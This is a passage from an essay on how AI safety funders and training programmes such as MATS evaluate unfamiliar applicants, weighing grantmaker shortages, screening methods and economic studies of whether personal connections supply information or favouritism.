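| All AI safety funders, 2026 (Hazell's estimate) | 30–60 | over $1 billion | about $17–33 million |

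The comparison with 2019 is rough because the 2019 figure covers every cause. Money per evaluator also isn't the same as applicants per evaluator, since renewing a $10 million grant doesn't take a thousand times as long as judging a request for $10,000. Still, money has grown much faster than the number of people who decide where it goes.

Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a spring hiring round for more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists. It expected to allocate about $1 billion that year across AI safety and the most dangerous biological risks, and wrote that its "biggest bottleneck is people, not funding". Luke Muehlhauser, who works on its AI governance grants, gave about the same figure for AI alone in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He reported that too few people had applied, that the organisation had extended the deadline by a week, and that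 it routinely hired fewer people than planned in its hiring rounds.

Mendel describes the same difficulty. When he was offered his job, the organisation told him that he was the only candidate left. He gives several reasons for the scarcity. The team wants people who could succeed as researchers, but most of them would rather do research. Candidates benefit from knowing the field and its people well, but those who do usually have settled jobs. Some strong researchers also lack other skills the role requires. The team was willing to lower its hiring bar slightly, but feared that lowering it a lot would do harm in the long run. Mendel conceded that this might be the wrong tradeoff.

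His own figures suggest that capacity isn't fixed. The technical team tripled its headcount in a year and made about three times as many grants, which it thinks did about as much good per dollar as earlier ones. The team was judging its own work, and it had good reason to encourage applicants. But if its assessment is even roughly right, it could have made good grants sooner by hiring sooner.

#### Would junior staff do?

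The blogger Scott Alexander pressed Muehlhauser on why the organisation couldn't hire some of the bright young people who want to work for effective altruist charities. Hazell had told Alexander that grantmakers needed to be fairly senior, with perhaps six years of experience. Alexander had stopped urging friends to apply for such jobs, because organisations pleaded for applicants and then rejected thousands of capable ones. If others have done the same, those rejections have caused some of the shortage of applicants.

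Muehlhauser partly disagreed with Hazell. He said that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, and named four colleagues who had joined his team early in their careers and were soon directing large sums. He said hiring more of them was limited by the number of experienced managers available to supervise them. A commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Four people are too few to establish a policy, but he had offered them as examples of how open the job was.

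Alexander also asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't copy the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, a month or two to look around and then distributes millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or it does harm and the fund should stop. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

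Muehlhauser answered that an organisation could do good work and still have a gap in its budget. The organisation might be looking for other donors, its next project might fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or his staff might not have had time to reassess it. He expected new recruits to spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding founders to supply it, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

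All five of Alexander's organisations were established groups with existing funders, so a quicker process for them would do little for applicants whom funders don't know. The move towards finding founders may even make things worse for those applicants, because Muehlhauser's team freed staff for it by closing a request for proposals that accepted uninvited applications. Muehlhauser said he would rather have had the staff for both.

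Hazell gives the most direct support for Alfrink's old diagnosis. While at Coefficient Giving, the richest funder in the field, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He gave no count, and he had a reason to stress the need because he was trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers, but he was an evaluator describing cases he saw himself.

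That funder is now training beginners. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for fellows to work as junior grantmakers and help lead real investigations. The technical team could presumably have started this earlier, when it had less money to give away and mistakes would have mattered less. But it would have needed someone to do the training, and until recently it had hardly anyone.

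#### Temporary evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve Recommenders in 2025. It planned to distribute $10 million to $20 million that year and ended up recommending $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that 89 organisations were recommended for funding and that about 86% of the money went to AI. For the main round of 2026, the fund again planned for twelve Recommenders, with six on the general track, three on the freedom track and three on the fairness track.

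Temporary appointments avoid the problem Mendel describes, because a researcher can evaluate grants for a few weeks without giving up research. But temporary evaluators still have limited time, which is why the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires its Recommenders only to skim each eligible application. If all twelve had worked full-time on the 2025 round for two months, which is probably an overestimate, they would have supplied two years of work, or one year for every $17 million. That ratio is better than the one for Coefficient Giving's technical team but about the same as Hazell's estimate for the field.

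### Cheaper ways to judge a stranger

Even a well-staffed funder can't spend ten hours on every applicant. The better test of the critics' case is whether funders could have used a quicker method to learn enough about people they didn't know.

#### Blind review

In a blind review, someone removes names and affiliations before the evaluator reads the proposal. Whittlestone suggested this to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019. Removing these details takes perhaps a few minutes of an administrator's time for each application, and it stops an evaluator from favouring a friend or a famous university.

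The main drawback of hiding names, as Zhang's account implies, is that evaluators can't judge whether the applicant can carry out the plan. In a field this small, they could also often guess the author from the topic. A fund could get some of the benefit by hiding names only during the quick first screen, when it discards the weakest proposals, and revealing them afterwards. That would protect unknown applicants from evaluators who read proposals from unfamiliar people less patiently. No AI safety funder seems to have published a trial of either version, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

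#### Work tests

Work tests have a better record in the movement, mainly in hiring. The Centre for Effective Altruism published data on 12 vacancies from January 2021 to April 2022. Fifty-two people applied for one of them, a product manager's job. The centre gave 28 a short interview and 20 a trial task. Seven had a longer interview, two did a work trial and one got the job.

By the centre's middle estimates for each stage (half an hour, one hour, two hours and 20 hours), the applicants spent a total of about 88 hours after submitting their forms. The two finalists' work trials accounted for 40 of those hours. This process was far less demanding than the 50-hour application that the unsuccessful job-seeker of 2019 described.

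The centre didn't publish how many hours its own staff spent, but with one interviewer at a time, the interviews would have taken 28 hours. If each trial task took half an hour to mark, marking would have added ten. Together, that is under an hour and a half for each person interviewed, plus the time spent supervising two work trials, compared with Habryka's five to ten hours. The centre saved time by giving everyone a short test and only a few people a long one.

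A work test can help only the applicants who get to take it. The centre treated unfamiliarity with effective altruism, like incomplete forms and gratuitous spelling mistakes, as a sign that an application was obviously below the bar. Membership in the movement could therefore affect the result before applicants reached the work test, the fairest part of the process. Experience in the job seems to have mattered less, since a staff member said that none of the final candidates had ever held the title of product manager. When the centre later advertised a similar job and the advert spread to job boards outside the movement, 113 people applied.

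The data show who passed each stage but not how well the recruits did afterwards, so they can't confirm that the tests picked the right people. A one-hour task also reveals little about honesty or how someone handles a dispute. Grant applicants are even harder to assess with a short task. An evaluator could ask a researcher to criticise a paper or plan an experiment, but a year of independent research depends on persistence and choosing good problems, which nobody can observe in a few hours.

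#### Small first grants

The small trial grants that Alfrink proposed let a funder see a grantee's actual work before committing more money. The Long-Term Future Fund's $10,000 minimum was an obstacle to such grants until EA Funds lowered it to $1,000 when it introduced rolling applications. The remaining obstacle is overhead, which Habryka estimated at about $2,000 per grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's quick grants come closest to a real trial of faster evaluation. A Speculator approves each grant after a fairly quick look, most organisations are paid within a month, and Recommenders later consider a larger sum. In 2025, organisations had received $6.74 million in quick grants by the time the Recommenders finished. The fund reports that only $0.59 million of this, about 9%, exceeded what the full process then recommended for each organisation.

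The $0.59 million seems to leave out quick grants to organisations for which the Recommenders eventually proposed nothing, which would be the clearest mistakes. The fast and slow evaluations may therefore have agreed less than this apparently very good result suggests. In the published list of grants, seven organisations received more in quick grants than the Recommenders proposed for them, and the excesses add up to exactly $0.59 million. All seven received a recommendation of some size.

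The two assessments weren't independent either. Recommenders have to skim an application because a Speculator has backed it, so they may start with a favourable impression. Both groups could also share blind spots. Their agreement shows that Speculators can predict what Recommenders will like, but it doesn't show that the projects succeeded.

Small grants also carry conditions that insiders find easier to meet. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't pay an individual without a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the money, and a company must already be incorporated and have a bank account. Terri Clark, a first-time applicant from a small town in Michigan, recounts in *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* that she formed a company to apply, and an online bank then rejected it. These difficulties were unrelated to the time it takes to evaluate a stranger.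 One of the fund's Recommenders had publicly offered to read draft descriptions, and his comments improved hers.

A trial grant is a poor test when a project could do harm before the review. A residential camp, for example, can go badly wrong in its first week. Trial grants also work badly for projects that need a year to produce anything, because the reviewer will end up judging the applicant's progress reports instead of results.

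#### Independent regrantors

Funders can vet a few people, called regrantors, and give each a budget to grant at their own discretion. This takes little of the funder's time, gets applicants a quick decision, and recruits evaluators who would never take a full-time job. A commenter on Mendel's post had sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten people whose judgement the commenter trusted. Many of them didn't want to leave research but would have been interested in regranting. Bergal had also mentioned turning the Long-Term Future Fund into a collection of independent regrantors, though she didn't expect to do it.

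The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators, who number about 40 according to Clark, are a kind of regrantor. One of sawyer's critics pointed out that a similar scheme at the Future Fund produced better grants than its open call, at least in the fund's own early judgement.

Of these methods, regranting helps unknown applicants least, because a regrantor saves time by already knowing the people she funds. Forty regrantors can reach many more applicants than one, but only if they know different people, and their contacts will overlap if a funder picks them from its own circle. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone Infrastructure offered an application form that took only an hour or two, which made it easy for strangers to apply, but it also said it selected its five or so evaluators partly for "networks including applicants/references".

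A funder could also choose regrantors by how well they assess applications in public. In July 2026 the platform grantmaking.ai announced a $1 million round with mostly public applications, and set aside $100,000 for the people who wrote the best comments on them to give away. Anyone could earn a budget by showing good judgement, without knowing the organisers. The experiment is small, but it addresses the "vetting of grantmakers" more directly than anything funders tried in 2019.

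#### Shared applications

Funders can also avoid repeating one another's work by using a common application, where an applicant fills in one form and several funders read it and share what they learn. A commenter proposed this as early as 2018. The EA Angel Group, a circle of individual donors, tried to arrange something similar with EA Grants, another scheme in the movement. In the comments on *EA is vetting-constrained*, one of the group's organisers reported that it took about five months even to discuss sharing proposals. In the meantime, the group's own members referred fewer projects than he had hoped. The delay was an administrative failure that would have been fairly easy to avoid without scarce expertise.

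Sharing applications has since become practical. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026, collects applications for several funders and expects to distribute about $20 million in its first round. It uses the S-Process and divides the cost of a project among the funders who want to support it. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it forwarded almost every application whose applicant had agreed to share it.

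A shared form doesn't add evaluation hours, and sharing opinions along with it could do harm. If every funder on a platform can see that a respected evaluator disliked a project, they may all drop it, much as three funders left Alfrink's second start-up to a fourth. Under the S-Process, by contrast, a project needs only a few enthusiasts. In 2025 the six general Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund allotted $12,000 to PIBBSS, a research organisation now called Principles of Intelligence, while the three on the freedom track allotted it just over $1 million. The general Recommenders may have given little because the freedom track had already met the need, so the gap may overstate their disagreement. But the organisation would probably have received much less if only the general track had considered it.

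Lightcone Commons charges funders 3% for running the platform and pays evaluators 2% of the money they recommend. The total of 5% is the share of its money that a commenter wanted the Long-Term Future Fund to spend on staff in 2019. On $20 million, the evaluators would receive $400,000, enough for 2,000 hours at $200 an hour. Funders are evidently now willing to pay for evaluation. But if each evaluator earns a share of what she herself recommends, she will earn nothing for spending ten hours finding out that a stranger is unsuitable.

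## How much a personal connection reveals about an applicant

An evaluator who skips those ten hours and backs an applicant she knows assumes she has already learned most of what she needs. Defenders think she often has, because she has seen the applicant work. Critics think the connection mainly makes her like the applicant. Economists have studied the same question in the decisions of grant reviewers, professors and employers, and tried to measure how much of a connected applicant's advantage comes from information and how much from bias.

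### How a fair evaluator ends up choosing acquaintances

Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, modelled an employer choosing from a large pool of applicants, some from her own group and some not. Everyone knows that the groups are equally good, and she has no preference for either, but she can judge members of her own group more accurately. If she hires the applicant who looks best to her, that person is still likely to come from her group.

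This happens because a sensible evaluator who knows little about someone assumes they are about average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants' true quality averages 50 points with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, and that a fund wants people above 60. The evaluator knows her acquaintances well, so her estimates of their quality range widely, with a standard deviation of 8. She knows strangers only from a form, so her estimates for them stay closer to the average, with a standard deviation of 4. About 11% of acquaintances but only 0.6% of strangers will then get an estimate above 60. From 40 acquaintances and 160 strangers, she will choose about four acquaintances and one stranger, although about 25 of the strangers are truly above 60.

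The effect reverses if the bar is low. If the fund accepted everyone with an estimate above 40, the evaluator would turn down about one acquaintance in ten and hardly any strangers, because she knows her acquaintances' faults as well as their strengths. An evaluator who used her connections only for information would therefore sometimes reject a friend whose application looked excellent.

Cornell and Welch predicted that this kind of discrimination would be most likely to occur and persist where quality matters but is hard to observe, which fairly describes independent AI safety research. If their model applies, grantmakers could end up funding mostly people they know even if they weren't making excuses or favouring friends. Telling them to be fairer would then change little, because they would need better information about strangers. But the model assumes that evaluators judge their own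 group more accurately, and it doesn't establish whether they are also biased towards its members.

### An invented grant round

The value of examining strangers depends on how many are good, how reliably evaluators spot the good ones and how much harm mistakes do. The following example is invented, except for the time needed to check a stranger, which is the midpoint of Habryka's range of five to ten hours.

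A hypothetical fund receives 200 applications, 40 from people its evaluators know and 160 from strangers. A fifth of each group is strong, which makes eight acquaintances and 32 strangers. The evaluators recognise three quarters of the strong applicants they examine. If they fund only people they know, they find six of the 40 strong applicants. Examining every stranger for 7.5 hours takes 1,200 hours, about seven months of one person's work, and finds 24 more. Each of those 24 takes 50 hours to find, which costs $4,250 at the $85 an hour from the 2019 discussion, or about a seventh of a $30,000 grant.

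So far the critics are clearly right, but the evaluators will also accept some weak applicants. Suppose that after 7.5 hours they accept 10% of the 128 weak strangers, or about 13 people. Suppose they know their acquaintances better and accept only 2% of the 32 weak ones, or less than one person on average. A one-hour check of each stranger might find half of the strong ones and let through 20% of the weak ones. The table counts each strong grant as one unit of good and subtracts the harm done by the weak ones.

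| Harm done by each weak grant | Acquaintances | Strangers, 7.5 hours each | Strangers, one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.0 | +24.0 | +16.0 |
| 1 | +5.4 | +11.2 | −9.6 |
| 2 | +4.7 | −1.6 | −35.2 |
| 5 | +2.8 | −40.0 | −112.0 |
| 10 | −0.4 | −104.0 | −240.0 |

If a weak grant does less than about 1.9 units of harm, the fund should examine strangers carefully and back the good ones. Between about 1.9 and 9.4, it should fund only acquaintances, and above 9.4 it shouldn't fund anyone. The middle range exists only because the evaluators make more mistakes about strangers. If 7.5 hours were enough to cut the error rate for strangers to 2% as well, any fund that could safely back its acquaintances could safely back strangers too.

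The example assumes that strangers are as good as acquaintances, but the Future Fund's disappointing open call suggests that they might be weaker. If only one stranger in 20 were strong, evaluators would find six strong people in the same 1,200 hours, at 200 hours each, and would wrongly accept about 15 weak ones. The fund would then lose by examining strangers if a weak grant did more than about 0.4 units of harm. The example also ignores what the money could have achieved elsewhere, so it understates the harm of every mistake.

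Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI safety funder. The gap in accuracy between acquaintances' and strangers' judgments matters most to the argument, and studies of other fields give some idea of its size.

### Reviewers who know the research

Committees of working scientists score grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that scored them. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

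Scientists tend to cite good researchers more often, so Li couldn't simply compare applicants whom reviewers had cited with the rest. Each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. She could also estimate the quality of rejected applications, because researchers often apply to the NIH with nearly finished work and publish it even if they're rejected. She matched application titles to papers that came out soon afterwards and counted the papers' citations.

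Li found that each extra permanent committee member whose work was related to an applicant's raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in the application's quality. Some of this effect was bias, since reviewers favoured applications in their own area regardless of quality, but they also distinguished good applications from bad ones more accurately in that area. Li estimated that if committees had treated these applicants as if they had no such connection, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%. In the published version of the study, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

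This result supports hiring specialists as evaluators more than relying on friends. A reviewer can cite someone's paper without having met them, so a professor unknown in AI safety could benefit from the same kind of expertise if the fund had an evaluator who read that professor's field. A large NIH committee also limits the influence of any one biased reviewer by averaging its members' scores. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager usually investigated each grant, so that manager's knowledge and bias both counted for more.

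Expertise doesn't always make reviewers kinder. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) describes an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers whose expertise was closer to the applicant's were harsher. Li's reviewers knew whose application they were reading. Experts may be strict about work in their own area but lenient towards people they recognise, which could explain the different results, though the two studies differ in other ways too.

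The estimate of 2% to 3% also leaves out anyone whom bias discouraged from applying. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worried that students from minorities or rural institutions might never enter a field that looked "very clubby". In Love's article *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li made a similar point about researchers who expect bias against their field or institution and so put less work into their research and applications. Such discouragement would be hard to detect in AI safety, because a funder that got few good applications from strangers might conclude that few good candidates existed outside its network.

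### Examiners chosen by lottery

Spain's system for promoting academics happened to provide a better test of personal connections. Between 2002 and 2006, an academic who wanted to become an associate or full professor had to pass a national exam before a committee of seven, which ministry officials chose by lottery from a pool of eligible examiners. If two candidates each had a co-author in the pool, chance could put one candidate's co-author on the committee and not the other's. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012) compares candidates like these across 967 exams. About 11% of applications succeeded, which made the exams roughly as competitive as a selective AI safety programme.

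They also checked the research that successful candidates published in the five years after the exam. Connected candidates should have done better than other successful candidates if examiners had used their connections to spot hidden talent, and worse if examiners had done them favours.

| Candidate's tie to an examiner | Change in chance of promotion | Later research record, compared with others promoted |
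|---|---|---|
| Doctoral adviser or co-author | +78% | worse |
| Colleague from the same university | +35% | worse |
| Weak tie, such as an examiner of the candidate's thesis | +19% | better, mainly for associate professors |
| Indirect tie, such as a shared adviser or co-author | no clear effect | not applicable |

The results for co-authors fit poorly with Habryka's argument that he learned most about people by working with them. Co-authors and doctoral advisers have worked with the candidate, yet the candidates who benefited from these ties had weaker records both before and after promotion. Zinovyeva and Bagues allowed that a co-author might know about other qualities, such as a candidate's willingness to help colleagues, but doubted that this could explain such a large advantage. In the published version (2015), they still concluded that bias outweighed information for advisers, colleagues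 and co-authors.

An examiner who had sat on the candidate's thesis committee seems to have been more useful. Most weak ties among candidates for associate professor were with such examiners. Each weak tie was associated with a later research record about a quarter of a standard deviation better than that of other successful candidates at that level. A thesis examiner has read a long piece of the candidate's work and usually questioned them about it, but hasn't necessarily become a friend. A funder could learn much the same about a stranger by reading one of their papers closely and discussing it with them for an hour.

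Habryka said that second-degree connections mattered a lot in the 2019 grant round. For the Spanish examiners, the closest equivalent was sharing an adviser, co-author or thesis examiner with an applicant, and this made no clear difference. But the examiners may not have known about these links, or may never have asked the shared contact for an opinion. A grantmaker who phones a trusted colleague about an applicant gets information that a shared name on two CVs doesn't provide.

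In smaller disciplines, candidates had more ties of every kind, and an adviser or co-author on the committee helped them more. AI safety is small enough for this to be worrying, though the study doesn't show why it happened. But examiners in Spain had stronger reasons to do favours than most grantmakers, because the jobs were usually permanent and a professor might one day need a vote from the person they had promoted. The rules on conflicts of interest had little effect. Of the 832 professors assigned to judge their own former doctoral students, only 22 withdrew.

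#### Separating information from favours

Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, analysed the Spanish data again without relying on later publications. They reasoned that examiners with private information would sometimes promote a connected candidate with a thin CV and reject one with a good CV. To someone who could see only the CVs, their decisions about connected candidates would look more random. A favour would have a different effect, because it would lower the pass mark for every connected candidate. In their simplest model, the chance of promotion rises with:

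(record + favour − pass mark) ÷ spread

The comparison assumes that examiners do no favours for unconnected candidates. When examiners have private information about a candidate, their judgements vary more for reasons the CV doesn't show. So if connected candidates' results depend less on their CVs, the examiners probably know something extra about them. If connected candidates also pass with weaker CVs in general, the examiners are probably doing them favours.

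Candidates who knew at least one eligible examiner, but had none of them drawn to assess them, had an average promotion chance of 8%. Drawing an examiner they knew would have raised it to about 14%. The examiner's knowledge of the candidate accounted for 63% of this advantage among candidates for associate professor, while favours accounted for 71% among candidates for full professor. This difference makes sense because senior academics have long public records, so an acquaintance has less to add.

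The result for associate professors gives defenders some support, since many applicants for AI safety grants are early in their careers. But that figure combines all kinds of connection. When Bramoullé and Huremović looked at advisers, co-authors and colleagues separately, they found that favours outweighed information even at the junior level. For weak ties at that level, they found an information effect and no sign of favours. Their estimates depend on assumptions about how examiners' judgements vary. They also come from the same exams as the earlier study, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between two countries would be.

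### Recommendations from employees

Ordinary employers use second-degree connections whenever they ask staff to recommend someone for a job. In *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2015) examined personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. The firms were more likely to hire applicants whom an employee had referred, even though these applicants had similar skills to the rest. Referred workers were about as productive as other workers on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred workers produced more patents.

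The patent result is probably the most relevant to AI safety, where organisations also hire people to produce new ideas. Referred and non-referred workers were similarly productive on most other measures, which suggests that a referral adds little to what an employer can learn from its usual checks, and that favouring referred applicants did no great harm to productivity. However, the study can't show how the rejected applicants would have performed.

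Referred workers also tend to stay longer. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) tested this by introducing referral programmes at random across a grocery chain. The programmes reduced staff turnover by 15%. Referred workers accounted for part of the reduction, but most of it came from other workers staying longer, apparently because they liked having a say in hiring. A firm that saw better results after introducing referrals could therefore wrongly conclude that its employees were good judges of their friends. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but of lower quality, so funders that pay evaluators or regrantors according to how much they recommend may get worse recommendations.

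Lower turnover would matter to an AI safety organisation that spends a year training each recruit, but much less to a funder making a six-month grant. Referrals can also be unfair even when they work. *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries* (Hoffman, 2017) lists shared values among their possible benefits, and nepotism and harm to under-represented minorities among their possible drawbacks. An employer that hires through friends to find people with shared values may get those drawbacks along with the benefit.

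### What became of the fund's grantees

AI safety has no study like those from Spain or the NIH. The closest is an informal review of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, including many that Habryka defended. Ozzie Gooen, who had received a grant in the April round, suggested the project to the researcher Nuño Sempere. By the time of the review, every grantee had had at least two years to produce something.

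For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and judged how the project had gone. He worked mostly alone and aimed to get 80% of the value in 20% of the time. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest.

| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
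| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. If meeting expectations counts as success, 48% of the grants in his table succeeded, accounting for 41% of the money. Leaving out the six grants he couldn't judge raises the share of successful grants to 65%. He found the result disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that deliberately took risks.

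The grades are relative to what Sempere expected, so they are hard to compare. He published only two of his assessments. He rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, as more successful than expected because average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. He acknowledged that the real test was whether the videos produced researchers or donors, which he couldn't measure. He judged that a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow had gone as expected, relying largely on the organiser's account.

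Sempere also found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. A funder can check an applicant's past work without knowing them, so this finding is a reason to look at people's records over asking who knows them. He noted that it suggests a path into the field in which people work for free, prove themselves and get paid later, and that this has tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it shuts out people who can't afford to work for free.

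He didn't compare grantees whom the managers knew with those they didn't. Some of the information needed for that comparison is public, because the Long-Term Future Fund's write-ups often explain how a manager had heard of a grantee. Matt Wage, another manager, wrote that several people the fund trusted had recommended the researcher Shahar Avin. Mikhail Yagudin wanted $28,000 to give copies of a rationalist Harry Potter story to young mathematicians. Habryka didn't know him and had no strong endorsement of him. He called this the weakest link in the argument for the grant, but supported it because Yagudin was working with two experienced teams and little could go wrong.

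Someone with access to Sempere's private grades could sort the grantees by how well the managers had known them. If the managers had demanded more from strangers than from friends, the strangers they funded should have done better than the friends. Equal success would therefore be a mildly good sign that the managers were fair, but no evidence about the strangers they had rejected. Sempere's review includes no rejected applicants, and funders rarely learn what became of them.

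The sample is also too small to support firm conclusions. Sempere graded 17 grants as either successes or disappointments. Suppose nine had gone to acquaintances and eight to strangers, and seven of the acquaintances had succeeded but only four of the strangers. The success rates would be 78% and 50%, but even if connections made no difference, chance alone would favour acquaintances by at least that much about one time in four.

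## What later evidence says about overlooked talent

Like Sempere, most organisations can find out what became of the people they accepted but not of the people they rejected. A programme that admits 100 people and later finds 80 of them doing good work knows it let in about 20 false positives. It can't tell whether it also turned away five people who would have done well, or 500.

Rejection can also change an applicant's later career. Someone who gives up and goes back to her old job will look, two years later, as if she had never been serious about AI safety. A long queue of applicants isn't evidence of missed talent either. Some may already be good enough to do the work, but others would need training first, and some would never be suitable.

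### How to find the people a programme missed

The easiest check is to look up rejected applicants a year or two later. If some of them are doing good work in the field, the programme probably missed talent that someone else recognised. Counting these people would be better than nothing, though the count would leave out everyone who gave up and include some people who had improved since they applied.

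Hardly any programme seems to have followed up the applicants it rejected. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 training programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. She is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes. She wrote that all 17 reject most applicants, score them numerically and keep their contact details, so they already have most of what they would need for a follow-up.

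She proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, since the two groups probably differ little in ability. Eighteen months after the decision, a researcher would check who was working full-time on AI safety and who had published, which is mostly public information. Programmes would need the applicants' consent or another documented legal basis. Most cohorts are so small that several programmes would have to pool their data.

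This comparison would mainly measure what a programme does for its participants. If the people who narrowly missed did just as well, the programme had turned away people as good as some of those it took. But if they did worse, the training might explain the whole difference. A programme could separate the effects of training and selection by giving, say, ten places by lottery to applicants slightly below its bar. They would get the same training as everyone else, so if they did equally well afterwards, the bar was keeping good people out.

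In the comments, someone with a background in global health urged MATS to admit its best applicants by lottery for one round. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that its mentors are unpaid, choose their own fellows and want to work only with the best. He also thought that AI would match human abilities in only a few years, and that a cohort's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters answered that her design wouldn't randomise anything or make any cohort worse. She was right, and none of Kidd's objections is a reason not to look up rejected applicants. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, so better evidence may exist.

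A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, said that the best three participants in a cohort of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, so comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would miss most of what matters. The commenter added that the worst mistake would be to reject an exceptional person, who might rank well below the cut-off.

Thomas-Walters cited one case in which that could easily have happened. A senior researcher reviewed his past assessments of 60 junior AI safety researchers. His average rating had barely changed, but individual ratings had typically moved up or down by 1.4 points out of ten. He had first rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average". A funder who backed only his early favourites would have missed both. This is one person's retrospective judgement, and it covers only people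 who had got far enough into the field for him to meet them.

### Interviewing unfamiliar candidates

Danielle Li, who studied the NIH's grant reviewers, later worked on how an employer could learn about people it would normally pass over. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses records from a Fortune 500 company choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. It compares the company's human screeners with two algorithms that estimated each applicant's chance of receiving and accepting an offer if interviewed. One algorithm picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The other added a bonus for uncertain estimates, so it favoured applicants unlike those the company already knew about.

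Suppose, with invented numbers, that two applicants each have an estimated 20% chance of being hired. The first resembles hundreds of past candidates, so her true chance is probably between 15% and 25%. The second has an unusual background, so his could be between 5% and 35%. The exploring algorithm compares the top of each range and picks the second applicant for an interview. Whether or not the company hires him, it learns more about applicants like him.

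| Who chose the interviewees | Share eventually hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm using the best estimate | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with a bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

Li and colleagues had to estimate the hiring rates for the algorithms, because the company had never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms picked. They based their estimates on interviewed applicants with similar CVs. This works only if the screeners knew nothing important that the CV left out, which is plausible because the screeners never met the applicants.

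The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others, which allowed a second check. Candidates who got past the strict screeners did no better later than those who got past the lenient ones, so the strict screeners had apparently turned away people about as good as the ones they kept. A funder that assigned applications to its managers at random could run the same test on its own records.

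The study is good evidence that this company missed talent at the CV stage. It shows that the company could have interviewed many more unfamiliar people and still hired a much larger share of its interviewees. It doesn't show that unfamiliar candidates are better than familiar ones, since the algorithm that stuck to proven types had the highest hiring rate. Being hired also depended on the company's own staff liking the candidate, so any prejudice among the interviewers would distort the measure. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small number of recruits, though these showed the same pattern.

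An AI safety funder would learn more slowly than the company, because it sees far fewer applicants and may wait a year to find out how a grant went. But the company explored by interviewing people, which costs little and does no harm if the candidate is weak. AI safety organisations could do the same without hiring or funding anyone they doubted.

### What the queue for MATS contains

Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Places grew much more slowly. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* reports 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In 2026 MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three and added a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field.

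Much of the rise reflects unmet demand for places, and some comes from people reapplying. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about a quarter, had applied before. They did better than newcomers, mostly because more of them passed the early screens. They may have improved since their last attempt, or MATS may have been wrong to reject them the first time. The application form recorded only whether they had applied before, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

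The fullest figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of application records that looks like an internal working document. One part, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), follows the summer 2026 applicants through the process.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' stage | 804 | 36.5% |
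| Invited to a work test or otherwise considered further | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS elsewhere gives a figure of about 600 for the mentors' stage, but that seems to cover only its main research track. Even by the higher count of 804, most applicants never reached a mentor, because language models had scored their materials below the cut-off. If MATS misses many good people, this screening is an obvious stage to check.

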